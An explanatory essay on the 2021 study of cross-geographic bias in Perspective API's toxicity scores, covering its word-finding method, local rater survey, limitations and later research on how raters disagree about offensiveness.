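# The 2021 study of cross-geographic bias in toxicity classifiers by Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues

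## What toxicity classifiers do and why the authors looked outside the West

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or abusive. Websites use such models to help moderate comments, which arrive faster than people can read them. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), by Sayan Ghosh, Dylan Baker, David Jurgens and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, presents a method for finding words that a classifier misjudges in posts from outside the West. The authors applied it to Perspective API, the toxicity classifier offered by Google's Jigsaw unit, using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They published the paper that November at a workshop on "noisy" text, meaning the informal writing of social media.

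Ghosh and Jurgens were at the University of Michigan, and Baker and Prabhakaran were at Google Research. Tech Policy Press's biography, *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, describes him as a senior staff research scientist there who co-leads a team on technology, AI, society and culture. Two of the four authors were therefore auditing their own employer's product, which is a potential conflict of interest, although the results were unfavorable to Google and Jigsaw's staff had already reported similar faults.

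### From labelled comments to a score

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how Jigsaw researchers built an early classifier. They started with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make you likely to leave the discussion. The researchers then trained a neural network to match the raters' labels as closely as possible. For Perspective, raters placed comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy", according to Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*.

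The network learns which features of the text tend to go with the label, without being given a definition of rudeness, and single words are among the easiest features to learn. If a word appears mostly in insulting comments, it can raise the score of even a friendly sentence. An insult that rarely appears in the training comments may not change the score. Both tendencies are called lexical bias, in which the model links a particular word with toxicity, or fails to, regardless of what the sentence says.

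A Perspective score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection with that even split. Few real comment sections look like that; in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues set aside for testing, 9.6% were toxic. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice as nasty as one at 0.4, or that 80% of raters objected to it. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked one without reporting it. Perspective also scores each text by itself, without considering who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what.

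None of this kept people from using it. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and made it free. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media ran it in their comment systems. Some sites used the scores to warn a commenter before posting, others to help moderators with their queue or to let readers hide comments. Researchers took it up as well. Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study Perspective, set aside 18 critiques, and sorted the rest by purpose:

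| Use of Perspective in research | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare against | 83 |
| Measuring the toxicity of online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering the text that trains language models | 29 |
| Grading or probing language models | 61 |

Most of these papers used Perspective to measure toxicity, so a word it scored wrongly could distort a finding about public debate or lead researchers to drop harmless text from a language model's training data. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026.

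### Over-flagging and missed abuse

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with four pairs of sentences from the Indian context. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. A Tamilian is a Tamil person, typically from the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and the first sentence is no ruder than the second. In another pair, a Hindi insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97.

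The Tamilian sentence is an example of over-flagging, or a false positive, in which harmless text gets a high score. The Hindi insult is an example of missed abuse, or a false negative, in which abusive text gets a low score. A moderator can normally trade one error against the other by moving the threshold, but here the harmless sentence scores far above the insult, so no threshold can catch the insult without also flagging the harmless sentence.

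These scores are from 2021 and are a limited guide to what Perspective would return later. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. By 2025, Perspective API's site also listed Hindi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) as supported languages.

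Over-flagging mostly harms writers, and the harm depends on what a site does with the score. Dixon and colleagues consider a model that scores comments too high whenever they contain the word "gay". If the site deletes everything above a threshold, people can no longer easily discuss subjects where the word comes up. If moderators review the highest scores first and then publish, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others, which disadvantages people who did not use it. If moderators publish in batches, there may be no unfair effect.

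Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, add that this bias also harms other readers. People with disabilities write about disability more than others do, so filters that flag the subject push them out of the conversation, and other readers see less discussion of disability. Even if a site only asks writers to reconsider "toxic" comments, it is telling some people that the way they describe themselves is offensive.

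Abuse that a classifier misses harms readers, especially the person it targets. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) note in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* that some writers face disproportionate censorship while some readers lack adequate protection. The Indian sentence pairs suggest that one population can suffer both. A Tamil user may have an ordinary remark about home held back and still get a Hindi insult in the replies.

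### What earlier audits needed in order to begin

Researchers had been finding errors of this sort for several years. Dixon and colleagues noticed that early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, and they traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. They listed 51 identity terms by hand and put such terms into template sentences, where swapping a single word shows how it affects the score. With 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, they could compare the model's errors for each term. They then balanced the training data for the affected words by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. This reduced the bias and kept the model's overall accuracy about the same.

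Dialect can raise a score even when a sentence mentions no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 0.95. They also trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly classified 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The bias came partly from the labels. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to say that it could offend someone.

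Hutchinson and colleagues tested 56 phrases for people with disabilities. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03 on Perspective, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. They also replaced "he" or "she" with each phrase in 1,000 sentences from Reddit. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the score by 0.007 on average, and discouraged phrases raised it by 0.057. Some of that difference is appropriate, since a few of the discouraged phrases are insulting. For some disabilities, the effects were stronger than these averages, even with recommended wording.

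Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell tested whether changing a famous person's name in a sentence changed its toxicity score. A toxicity model that they do not identify gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. They also replaced pronouns in real online comments with the names of controversial figures. Depending on the threshold, the choice of name could change the classification of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments classed as toxic. They concede that a name should sometimes affect the score, since comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi.

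Each of these audits relied on material that already existed or that the researchers could write themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues took their distinction between good and bad phrasing from three US organisations, and acknowledged that their study was limited to English and to American norms. Sap and colleagues could detect African American English because earlier researchers had built a dialect model from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race. The name-swapping method relies least on such material, since it needs no labelled comments and no particular social group. Its developers proposed using it to study caste, religion and nationality, though someone would still have to supply the names.

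Ghosh and colleagues set out to fill this gap. They wrote that researchers had studied only a few groups, those with available word lists or labelled data, and had largely ignored the non-Western world. An auditor who doesn't know that "Tamilian" is a risky word won't think to put it in a template. The 2021 paper therefore starts instead with tweets from the seven countries and finds the suspect words in them.

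### The case for looking beyond Western fairness

Earlier in 2021, Prabhakaran co-wrote *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), which addresses geography much more broadly. The paper argues that research on fair algorithms took its categories, data, legal ideas and philosophy from the West and treated them as universal. Of 138 papers at a leading conference on the subject in 2019 and 2020, the researchers found only one that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting.

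Their evidence comes from 36 interviews with researchers, activists and lawyers who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and from Indian news, policy documents and earlier research. Twenty-four of the 36 lived in India. Such interviews are useful for finding problems that outsiders would miss, but they cannot show how common each problem is, and the interviewees were mostly describing what happens to others.

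On data, the interviewees disputed the assumption that a dataset is a fair picture of the people in it. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and the missing half consisted mainly of women, rural people and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples of South Asia. Records of those who did appear could be wrong. Women often borrowed phones, so a phone number was a poor stand-in for a person, and male heads of household answered surveys on behalf of women. Several interviewees worried about safety apps, which rate neighbourhoods from reports by largely middle-class users and tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe. (Dalits are the people whom the caste system treats as lowest.)

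The lines of disadvantage also differ. Sambasivan and colleagues list caste, gender, religion, disability, class, sexual orientation and gender identity, and ethnicity. Some of these categories are familiar to Western researchers but work differently in India, where Christians, for example, are a small minority. A postcode is a weaker clue to who lives there than in the US, because slums and expensive houses can share one, while a surname can be a clue to both caste and religion. Slurs are the most directly relevant difference for a toxicity classifier. Sambasivan and colleagues mention "dhobi", literally a washerman, among the everyday slurs that people report as rampant online, and a list of offensive words drawn up in California would be unlikely to include it.

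The interviewees thought Indian users had almost no way to complain and get a mistake corrected. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Even companies with a complaints channel sometimes recognised an incident only after an activist had contacted staff directly. Western work on fairness can usually count on journalists, researchers and regulators to press a company once an audit finds a fault, but the interviewees said this pressure was weak in India.

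Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that Western methods do not transfer directly to India. Common fairness measures grew out of US anti-discrimination law, whereas India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas in education and government for historically oppressed groups. Tests that rely on personal names need large lists showing which names belong to which group, and India has no data comparable to the US census for this. They still recommend word-swapping tests with Indian categories as a possible starting point, but warn that localising a model's fairness without changing anything else "can be window dressing". That warning also applies to the toxicity audit, because correcting the score for "Tamilian" would prevent some wrongful blocks, but writers who were still wrongly blocked would have nobody to appeal to.

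In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, again including Prabhakaran, applied the argument to language technology. They swapped Indian identity terms in English sentences and ran the sentences through a common sentiment model, which rates text as positive or negative. "Dalit", "OBC" (an official abbreviation for disadvantaged castes), "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them.

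The researchers measured how strongly two language models tied personal names to gender stereotypes. One of them, MuRIL, had more Indian text in its training data. MuRIL looked less biased than the other model when tested with American names, but it had learned more stereotyped associations with Indian names. A test using only American names would therefore have falsely reassured users.

Making the right list is hard, though, because India has thousands of caste identities and hundreds of regional ones, and no authoritative source records them all. Bhatt and colleagues collected stereotypes about region and religion from six Indian raters. They also tried to collect them for caste and gender identity but could not get reliable results. They thought this might be because the raters did not know those communities well enough.

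## How the study found misjudged words

Ghosh and colleagues took their words from tweets, so they didn't have to decide in advance which words to test. The first phase found words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic in one country. The second phase put each of those words into template sentences to see whether the word itself changed the score. Neither phase needs labelled posts or any knowledge of the model's workings, so an outsider can audit a commercial classifier this way.

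### The tweets

The tweets date from 2018 and 2019 and come from Twitter's Decahose, a stream that carried a random sample of about 10% of all tweets. The authors chose countries with many English speakers online but left out those that are primarily Anglophone, because they wanted to see how models handle "non-standard" English. They removed links, hashtags, numbers and special characters, put everything in lower case, and reduced words to their dictionary forms so that singulars and plurals would count together. (This last step was imperfect, since plurals such as "muslims" still appear in the published lists.)

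| Country | Tweets (millions) | Terms from phase 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11.6 | 666 | muslims, journo, presstitutes |
| Pakistan | 11.8 | 616 | feminists, mullah, khawaja |
| Nigeria | 10.9 | 543 | africa, virgin, mumu |
| Ghana | 9.3 | 377 | nigerian, devil, kwasia |
| Jamaica | 2.9 | 260 | blacks, pickney, unnu |
| Mexico | 14.6 | 665 | gringos, racist, pendejo |
| Philippines | 12.4 | 575 | colonizers, stans, delulu |

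Some of these words are insults. "Presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute", is a slur for journalists. "Mumu" means "fool" in Nigerian Pidgin, as does "kwasia" in Twi, a Ghanaian language. Others are harmless. "Khawaja" is a surname, and in Jamaican Patois "pickney" means "child" and "unnu" is a plural "you".

The authors do not state how they assigned tweets to countries, whether they filtered them by language, or what Perspective score they required to count a tweet as toxic. The missing score matters most because a lower cut-off would count many more tweets as toxic and could change which words stand out.

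### Phase 1: words that are common in toxic tweets

A word can be common in high-scoring tweets because the model has learned to treat it as offensive, so its presence raises the score. It can also be common there without affecting the score, for example if it names a group that people often abuse. Phase 1 collects both kinds of word, and phase 2 separates them.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* that the obvious ways of comparing word counts give misleading results, using US Senate speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, "to" and "the" came out as highly partisan, because common words show the largest random differences. When they compared odds instead, rare words came out as the most partisan. Republicans had 5.4 times the odds of using a form of "baby", which makes sense, but 7.4 times the odds of using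 "April".

Their remedy, which Ghosh and colleagues adopted, is to divide the (logged) odds ratio by its own uncertainty. Suppose a word appears *a* times among the *A* words of the toxic tweets, and *b* times among the *B* words of the non-toxic ones. Add *p* imaginary occurrences to each side, out of *P* imaginary words, where *p*/*P* is the word's usual share of all words. Then:

log-odds ratio = ln( (a + p) / (A + P − a − p) ) − ln( (b + p) / (B + P − b − p) )

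variance ≈ 1 / (a + p) + 1 / (b + p)

z = log-odds ratio / √variance

Statisticians call the imaginary words an informed Dirichlet prior. The prior moves each word's estimated frequency toward its ordinary frequency, so a few chance occurrences count for less. A positive z means the word is more common in toxic tweets, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In an example with invented counts, a country's toxic tweets contain 1 million words, its non-toxic tweets contain 9 million, and the prior is worth 100,000 words. One word appears 60 times in the toxic tweets and 90 times in the non-toxic ones. It therefore occurs 15 times per million words overall, so *p* is 1.5. Its log-odds ratio is 1.72, the variance is 0.027 and z is 10.4. A second word appears only 2 times in the toxic tweets and 3 times in the non-toxic ones. Its log-odds ratio is also 1.72, but its variance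 is 0.82, so z is 1.9, just short of the threshold.

A high z-score does not show whether a word is insulting. Hutchinson and colleagues had computed the same score for comments that mention mental illness, and "homeless" (12.2) and "guns" (8.4) were among the most over-represented words. People often mention those subjects when they discuss mental illness.

On its own, the log-odds step mostly returned swear words that are common everywhere, so Ghosh and colleagues added a test for words typical of one country. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen had used this test in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (2012) to find words that distinguish men's tweets from women's. Chang and McKeown had adapted it in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* (2019) to compare writing about men with writing about women.

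For this test, the authors took an equal number of toxic tweets from each country, matching the country with the fewest. If word *i* appears kᵢ times among the *N* words of this balanced collection, they describe its underlying rate with a probability distribution:

rate of word i ~ Beta(kᵢ, N − kᵢ)

The distribution centres on kᵢ/N and narrows as the counts grow. It gives the word's expected count in country *j*'s tweets if its rate were the same everywhere, and the probability of a count at least as high as the actual one. The authors kept the word for that country if this probability was 0.05 or less.

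As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the seven countries contributes 1 million words, and a swear word appears 7,000 times in all, 1,020 of them in India. That is close to the 1,000 an even split would give India, so the test drops the word. If another word appears 70 times, 45 of them in India, the test keeps it because an even split would give India only 10.

Chang and McKeown, like Bamman and colleagues, applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when researchers test thousands of words at once. Ghosh and colleagues report no such correction. Without one, about 50 of every 1,000 words with no real tie to a country would pass the second test by chance, though the log-odds step would already have removed many of them. Bamman and colleagues also counted how many people used each word. Ghosh and colleagues counted how many times it occurred, so a single prolific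 account could help put a word on their list.

### Phase 2: what a word does to a sentence

The authors sort the words from phase 1 by two distinctions. An association between a word and toxicity is *causal* if the word itself raises the model's score, and *correlational* if the word merely appears in tweets that score high for other reasons. It is *desirable* if a good model ought to treat the word as toxic, and *undesirable* if it ought not to. Their examples for India fill all four combinations:

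| | Causal: the word raises the score | Correlational: the word does not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Desirable** | "bastard" (correct) | the Hindi insult that scored 0.10 (missed abuse) |
| **Undesirable** | "hindus" (over-flagging) | "indian" (correct) |

To find out which words raise the score, Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 template sentences, most of them about a "person", and recorded Perspective's score for each. Ten are neutral, such as "You are a person", and score between 0.05 and 0.12. The other 23 are hostile and score between 0.24 ("These people don't make any sense") and 0.89 ("Person sucks"). They used templates instead of real comments, which the 2019 name-swapping study had used, because they thought the other words in real comments would introduce too many unknown effects.

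The researchers kept only nouns and named entities, which made up 77% of the terms. They substituted each term for "person" in the templates and used the resulting 33 scores, in a fixed order, as that term's vector. On a graph of new scores against original ones, the points for a word with no effect lie along the diagonal, and those for a severe insult form a nearly flat line close to the top.

The k-means algorithm then sorted the vectors into groups. It begins with *k* provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. The authors tried values of *k* from 3 to 6 and chose 4 by inspection, because fewer groups merged words that behaved differently and more groups left some with very few words. These were the results for India:

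| Cluster | Effect on the template scores | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Raises them, most of all in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, christian, jews, pakistani, australian, feminist, communist |
| C1 | Raises all of them to a very high level | morons, fools, scum, hypocrite, imbecile |
| C2 | Raises low scores much as C0 does, but hardly changes high ones | terrorist, corrupt, useless, donkey, presstitute |
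| C3 | Hardly changes any of them | journalist, child, wife, country, congi |

The classifier is working as intended on the words in C1. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret the results for C0 as over-flagging, since most of its words name a religion, a nationality or a political outlook. They had not searched for any of these categories.

Prabhakaran and colleagues read C2 as a sign that the model only weakly recognizes some local slurs. For instance, Perspective gave a sentence about "presstitutes" a score of 0.18, but 0.71 when the word was replaced with "prostitutes in the press". But C2 also contains ordinary English words of abuse, and many of its sample words are adjectives, such as "filthy" and "selfish". "You are a filthy" isn't a grammatical sentence, so grammar may explain part of the C2 pattern.

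C3 mixes two kinds of word that can't be distinguished by their scores alone. "Child" has no effect because it is harmless, while "Congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, has none because the model doesn't recognize it. The four clusters therefore don't match the four combinations exactly, and "indian", the paper's example of a harmless correlation, ended up in C0.

### Why the authors did not use an average

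A simpler measure would have been the average difference between the new score and the original, which Prabhakaran and colleagues used for names in 2019, but this can be the same for words that behave quite differently. For example, if three templates score 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80 (again, invented numbers), one word might change the scores to 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, and another to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. Both words raise the scores by 0.20 on average. The first has its largest effect on a sentence that is already fairly hostile, much like the words in C0, while the second makes a neutral sentence look toxic and adds almost nothing to the hostile ones.

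The mean also depends on which sentences the researcher uses. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that names changed a comment's score less when the comment already scored high, with a correlation of −0.48. Some of this is unavoidable because scores cannot exceed 1, so a template that scores 0.89 has little room to rise. Keeping all 33 scores, rather than only their mean, preserves the whole pattern.

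For C0, the authors take the large changes in the middle of the range as a sign of undesirable bias. That interpretation is open to question because every template in that part of the range is hostile. A good classifier should score "A Muslim disgusts me" higher than "A person disgusts me", because the first is bigotry and the second expresses dislike of an individual. Sentences with no hostility in them are better evidence of over-flagging. For example, Perspective gave a prayer for suffering "muslims" 0.67 and the same prayer for suffering "people" 0.36.

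Whether an association is desirable is also a value judgement, which templates can't settle. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) redrew the two distinctions with their own choice of words and put "feminazi" and "commie" among the terms that a model should treat as abusive. A moderator who wants to allow rough political argument might disagree. Ghosh and colleagues then asked people in the countries themselves how offensive the words in their study were.

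The boundaries between clusters are also fairly loose. "Liberals" is in C0 for India but C3 for Pakistan, and one of India's C1 insults is in C2 for Pakistan. The templates and classifier were the same for both countries, so the words most likely moved because k-means groups each word relative to the others on its country's list. The authors warn that C0 and C3 may not mean the same thing in every country.

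### Limits of the search

The biggest weakness is that the study relies on Perspective's own scores to determine which tweets count as toxic. If Perspective doesn't recognize a slur, Phase 1 can find it only if it tends to appear in tweets that score high for another reason, such as a nearby English swear word. If people mostly use the slur in tweets that score low, those tweets count as non-toxic and the slur looks harmless. The search is therefore better at finding over-flagging than missed abuse, and it may do worst with the kinds of abuse that Perspective is worst at detecting. Caste slurs may be an example, since the everyday ones that Indian interviewees had described to Sambasivan and her co-authors could easily appear in tweets with no other offensive word, and none of the sample words published for India is a caste term.

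The study also has no American or British tweets, so the Beta test can pick out words that are more typical of India than of the other six countries, but not words that are more typical of India than of the West. If Perspective misjudged a word equally often in all seven countries, the test would tend to drop it. The authors also didn't measure how often Perspective was wrong in each country. That would have required labelled tweets, and they used labelled posts only to test a separate model they had trained. The word lists show that Perspective makes certain kinds of mistake, but not that it makes more of them in Ghana than in Ohio. Lwowski, Rad and Rios did compare performance by place in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022), and found that current models did not generalise across locations.

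The results also provide less information about English dialects than the choice of countries suggests, because many of the terms are Spanish, Hindi, Twi or Tagalog. Mexico is the only Spanish-speaking country of the seven, so almost any Spanish word common in toxic tweets would look typically Mexican. And because the method counts single words, it can't detect whether a classifier misjudges a dialect's sentence structure.

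The study does pick up local vocabulary, often in posts that mix languages, and Perspective seems to handle it unevenly. The Spanish insults "idiota" and "pendejo" are in Mexico's C1, so Perspective evidently recognised them. "Kwasia" is in Ghana's C3 and "eediat", a Jamaican spelling of "idiot", is in Jamaica's, so both had little effect on the scores. These are only sample words, but even a rough picture was useful at the time because, according to the survey by Garg and colleagues, extensive research on toxicity bias in non-English and mixed-language text did not yet exist.

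The templates add some noise. "I really dislike person" is odd English even before any substitution, and inserting a plural can produce "You are a muslims". Five templates contain "people" but not "person", and the authors do not explain how they substituted words in those. They also did not test how much awkward grammar affects the scores, so small differences between words deserve little weight.

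Ghosh and colleagues warn mainly against overconfidence in the method. Finding no bias in a new model does not prove that the model has none, and correcting a model for the listed words may leave the underlying bias in place. Some of the words name people whom abusive tweets target, so publishing the lists could distress those people again or draw new attacks. A list of local slurs could help a human rights group monitor hate speech, but it could also help someone spread it. The authors urge caution in sharing the method, though they also promised to release all the code and data needed to replicate their results.

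## What local raters judged offensive

To check the clusters against local opinion, Ghosh and colleagues paid people in the countries themselves to rate the words.

### The survey

The authors recruited 25 people per country through Qualtrics, a survey company. Each person dragged 60 words into four boxes labeled inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive, or "don't know this word". Ten of the 60 were control words, and the authors removed the ratings of anyone who got more than three of those wrong. The other 50 came from the 250 words being tested in that country, and each of those words received five ratings. Raters spent about eight minutes on the task and earned between $6.50 and $12.50, depending on the country. The authors failed to recruit raters in Jamaica, so the survey covers six of the seven countries.

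Prabhakaran and colleagues reasoned that if Perspective over-flags the words in C0, local raters should find them no more offensive than the words in C3, which hardly change its scores. If it misses abuse in C2, raters should find the words there more offensive than those in C3, and perhaps as offensive as the plain insults in C1.

The ratings, which the authors converted to a scale from 0 to 1, mostly fit the expected pattern. In every country surveyed, C2 scored higher than C3 and lower than C1. C0 and C3 were often very close, and in India the difference between them was not statistically significant.

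Indian raters found the cluster containing "muslim" about as offensive as C3, the cluster containing "child", which is good evidence of over-flagging. But unrecognised slurs such as "Congi" raise C3's average, so the similar ratings don't show that the terms in the "muslim" cluster are harmless.

The evidence of missed abuse is less direct. The survey confirms that India's C2 is fairly offensive as a group, but C2 includes ordinary English insults that would raise its rating anywhere, so the survey doesn't show how much of the offensiveness is due to local slurs such as "presstitute".

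### The Nigerian exception

Nigerian raters found C0 more offensive than C3, and even slightly more offensive than C2. These are some of the words in each cluster:

| Cluster | Sample words for Nigeria |
|---|---|
| C0 | feminist, junkie, africans, maggot |
| C1 | bastard, nitwit |
| C2 | nigerians, gangster, savage, goats |
| C3 | ladies, beings, ashawo, oshi |

Ghosh and colleagues thought the C0 words were slightly negative but not overly offensive. They concluded that people in a community interpret words differently from outsiders, so an audit should include local views.

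A simpler explanation is that the clustering worked less well for Nigeria. "Junkie" and "maggot" are also insults in American English, so recognizing them as offensive takes no local knowledge. C2 contains "nigerians", which probably lowered its average. If so, the raters behaved much as an outsider would expect, and k-means had grouped insults with harmless words.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Ghana's C0 also contains "maggot", and the Philippines' C0 contains "faker" and "skank", but Prabhakaran and colleagues single out only Nigeria as an exception. However, each sample has only four words from a much larger cluster.

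Ratings for individual words would help settle the matter by showing whether Nigerians objected to "feminist" or only to "maggot". A comparison group would also help. No Americans or Europeans rated the Nigerian words, so the authors' own expectations stand in for outsiders' judgments. On the published evidence, the clustering explanation seems at least as likely as the authors' explanation.

If Nigeria's cluster C0 mixes identity terms with real insults, lowering the classifier's scores for the whole cluster would reduce over-flagging but also let more abuse through.

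### Limits of the ratings

Raters saw each word by itself. "Goats" is harmless in a post about farming and rude in a post about politicians, but raters could express this only by choosing "sometimes offensive". Later studies avoid this problem by asking native speakers to label whole tweets.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose inoffensive counts as 0, sometimes offensive as 0.5 and highly offensive as 1. A word averages 0.4 if three people call it inoffensive and two call it highly offensive, but also if one person calls it inoffensive and four call it sometimes offensive. A moderator might want to treat these two words differently.

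Prabhakaran and colleagues present the results mainly as charts of whole clusters, so readers can't look up a word or see exactly how large a gap is. They also don't explain how they chose the 250 words from the longer lists or how they counted "don't know" answers. Those answers could be common in India, where a Hindi speaker may never have heard a Tamil insult.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their Indian raters may over-represent the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. This is a serious problem for caste insults in particular. Upper-caste raters may not find such a word offensive, or may not know that people use it as an insult, and the survey would then record it as harmless.

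### How much people in one country disagree

Baker and Prabhakaran, two of the 2021 authors, later worked on a much larger study of raters. The team recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Four of the countries were also in the 2021 study: India (444 people), Nigeria (366), Ghana (164) and Mexico (163). *D3CODE* (2024), by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, presents the ratings as a dataset, and *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), by the same team, analyses them.

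Participants rated whole comments instead of single words. The researchers took 4,554 English comments from two Jigsaw datasets and chose half of them because the original raters were likely to have disagreed about them. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated every comment. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own judgement.

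Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. With the lowest rating counted as 0, the Arab countries averaged 1.19 and Latin America 1.13. Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) both averaged 0.80. The differences persisted after the researchers accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status. They were smaller, but still present, among raters who had received the definition.

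Differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Two Nigerian raters could easily disagree more than the average Nigerian rater and the average German rater.

This affects how far to trust the 2021 ratings. Averaging five raters cuts the variance due to individuals to a fifth, or about 8 on the same scale, which is still more than double the 3.6 for country and region together. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a word's rating in the 2021 survey may depend more on which five people rated it than on their country. The cluster results are more reliable as long as each rater saw words from several clusters, because a harsh rater would then have raised the averages of all of them and left the gaps between them much the same.

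Davani and colleagues also tried to explain why people disagree. Participants answered a 36-item questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation) helped to explain the differences between regions. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05.

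The researchers' conclusion that individuals' moral values matter far more than geography goes somewhat beyond these results. The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between people, including how readily they give high ratings, and 0.14 points is a small effect. A country's average care score had no statistically significant effect, but its estimated effect was larger (0.27), and an effect would be hard to detect with only 21 countries.

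They also compared Perspective's scores with the majority vote in each region. The scores matched best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers were particularly concerned about the low match with North America, where they assumed most websites using the English model were based. They suggest the pattern arises because companies training such models hire many raters from the Global South. If so, Perspective doesn't reflect only Western judgements. This result doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because comments from Jigsaw's English datasets would contain few of the local slurs in the 2021 word lists.

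Grouping people by country can also hide differences between groups within a country. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Prabhakaran, asked 637 people how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. They recruited almost equal numbers from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. To measure how far a group shares a distinct view, they divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means no distinct view. All Black raters together scored 1.12 and all Generation Z raters 1.04, but Black raters from Generation Z scored 1.39. An average for either broad group would partly hide the smaller group's view.

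Rastogi and colleagues found that the new raters' judgements differed considerably from those of people trained in a written safety policy, who had already rated the same images. Training raters in a policy therefore doesn't remove the need to ask other people. The researchers favoured images that had divided the trained raters, though, so disagreement over a typical image is probably lower.

### Whose judgement should set the standard

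The 2021 paper uses the average local rating as the standard for checking the classifier. Later studies make that harder to defend, because the same ratings can lead to opposite conclusions depending on how researchers combine them.

One comment in the D3CODE data begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) groups raters by their countries' scores on a global survey of values. None of the eight raters from more secular countries found the comment at all offensive, while all five from more traditional countries with a similar emphasis on self-expression did. A majority vote of all 13 raters would treat the comment as harmless, but a rule that protects any group that objects would flag it.

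In most of the datasets Saakyan and colleagues examined, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one of up to four cultural groups. The figure depends on their threshold for "unsafe", which was usually any rating above the lowest, and on how certain they had to be that only one group objected. When they required more certainty, the share fell to about 3%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues set their threshold on the assumption that missing something harmful is a serious error. Wrongly removing a comment is also a serious error for a toxicity classifier. A site that hid everything one cultural group disliked would catch more abuse, but it would also hide criticism of the Catholic Church, and the people who wrote that criticism would consider this over-flagging.

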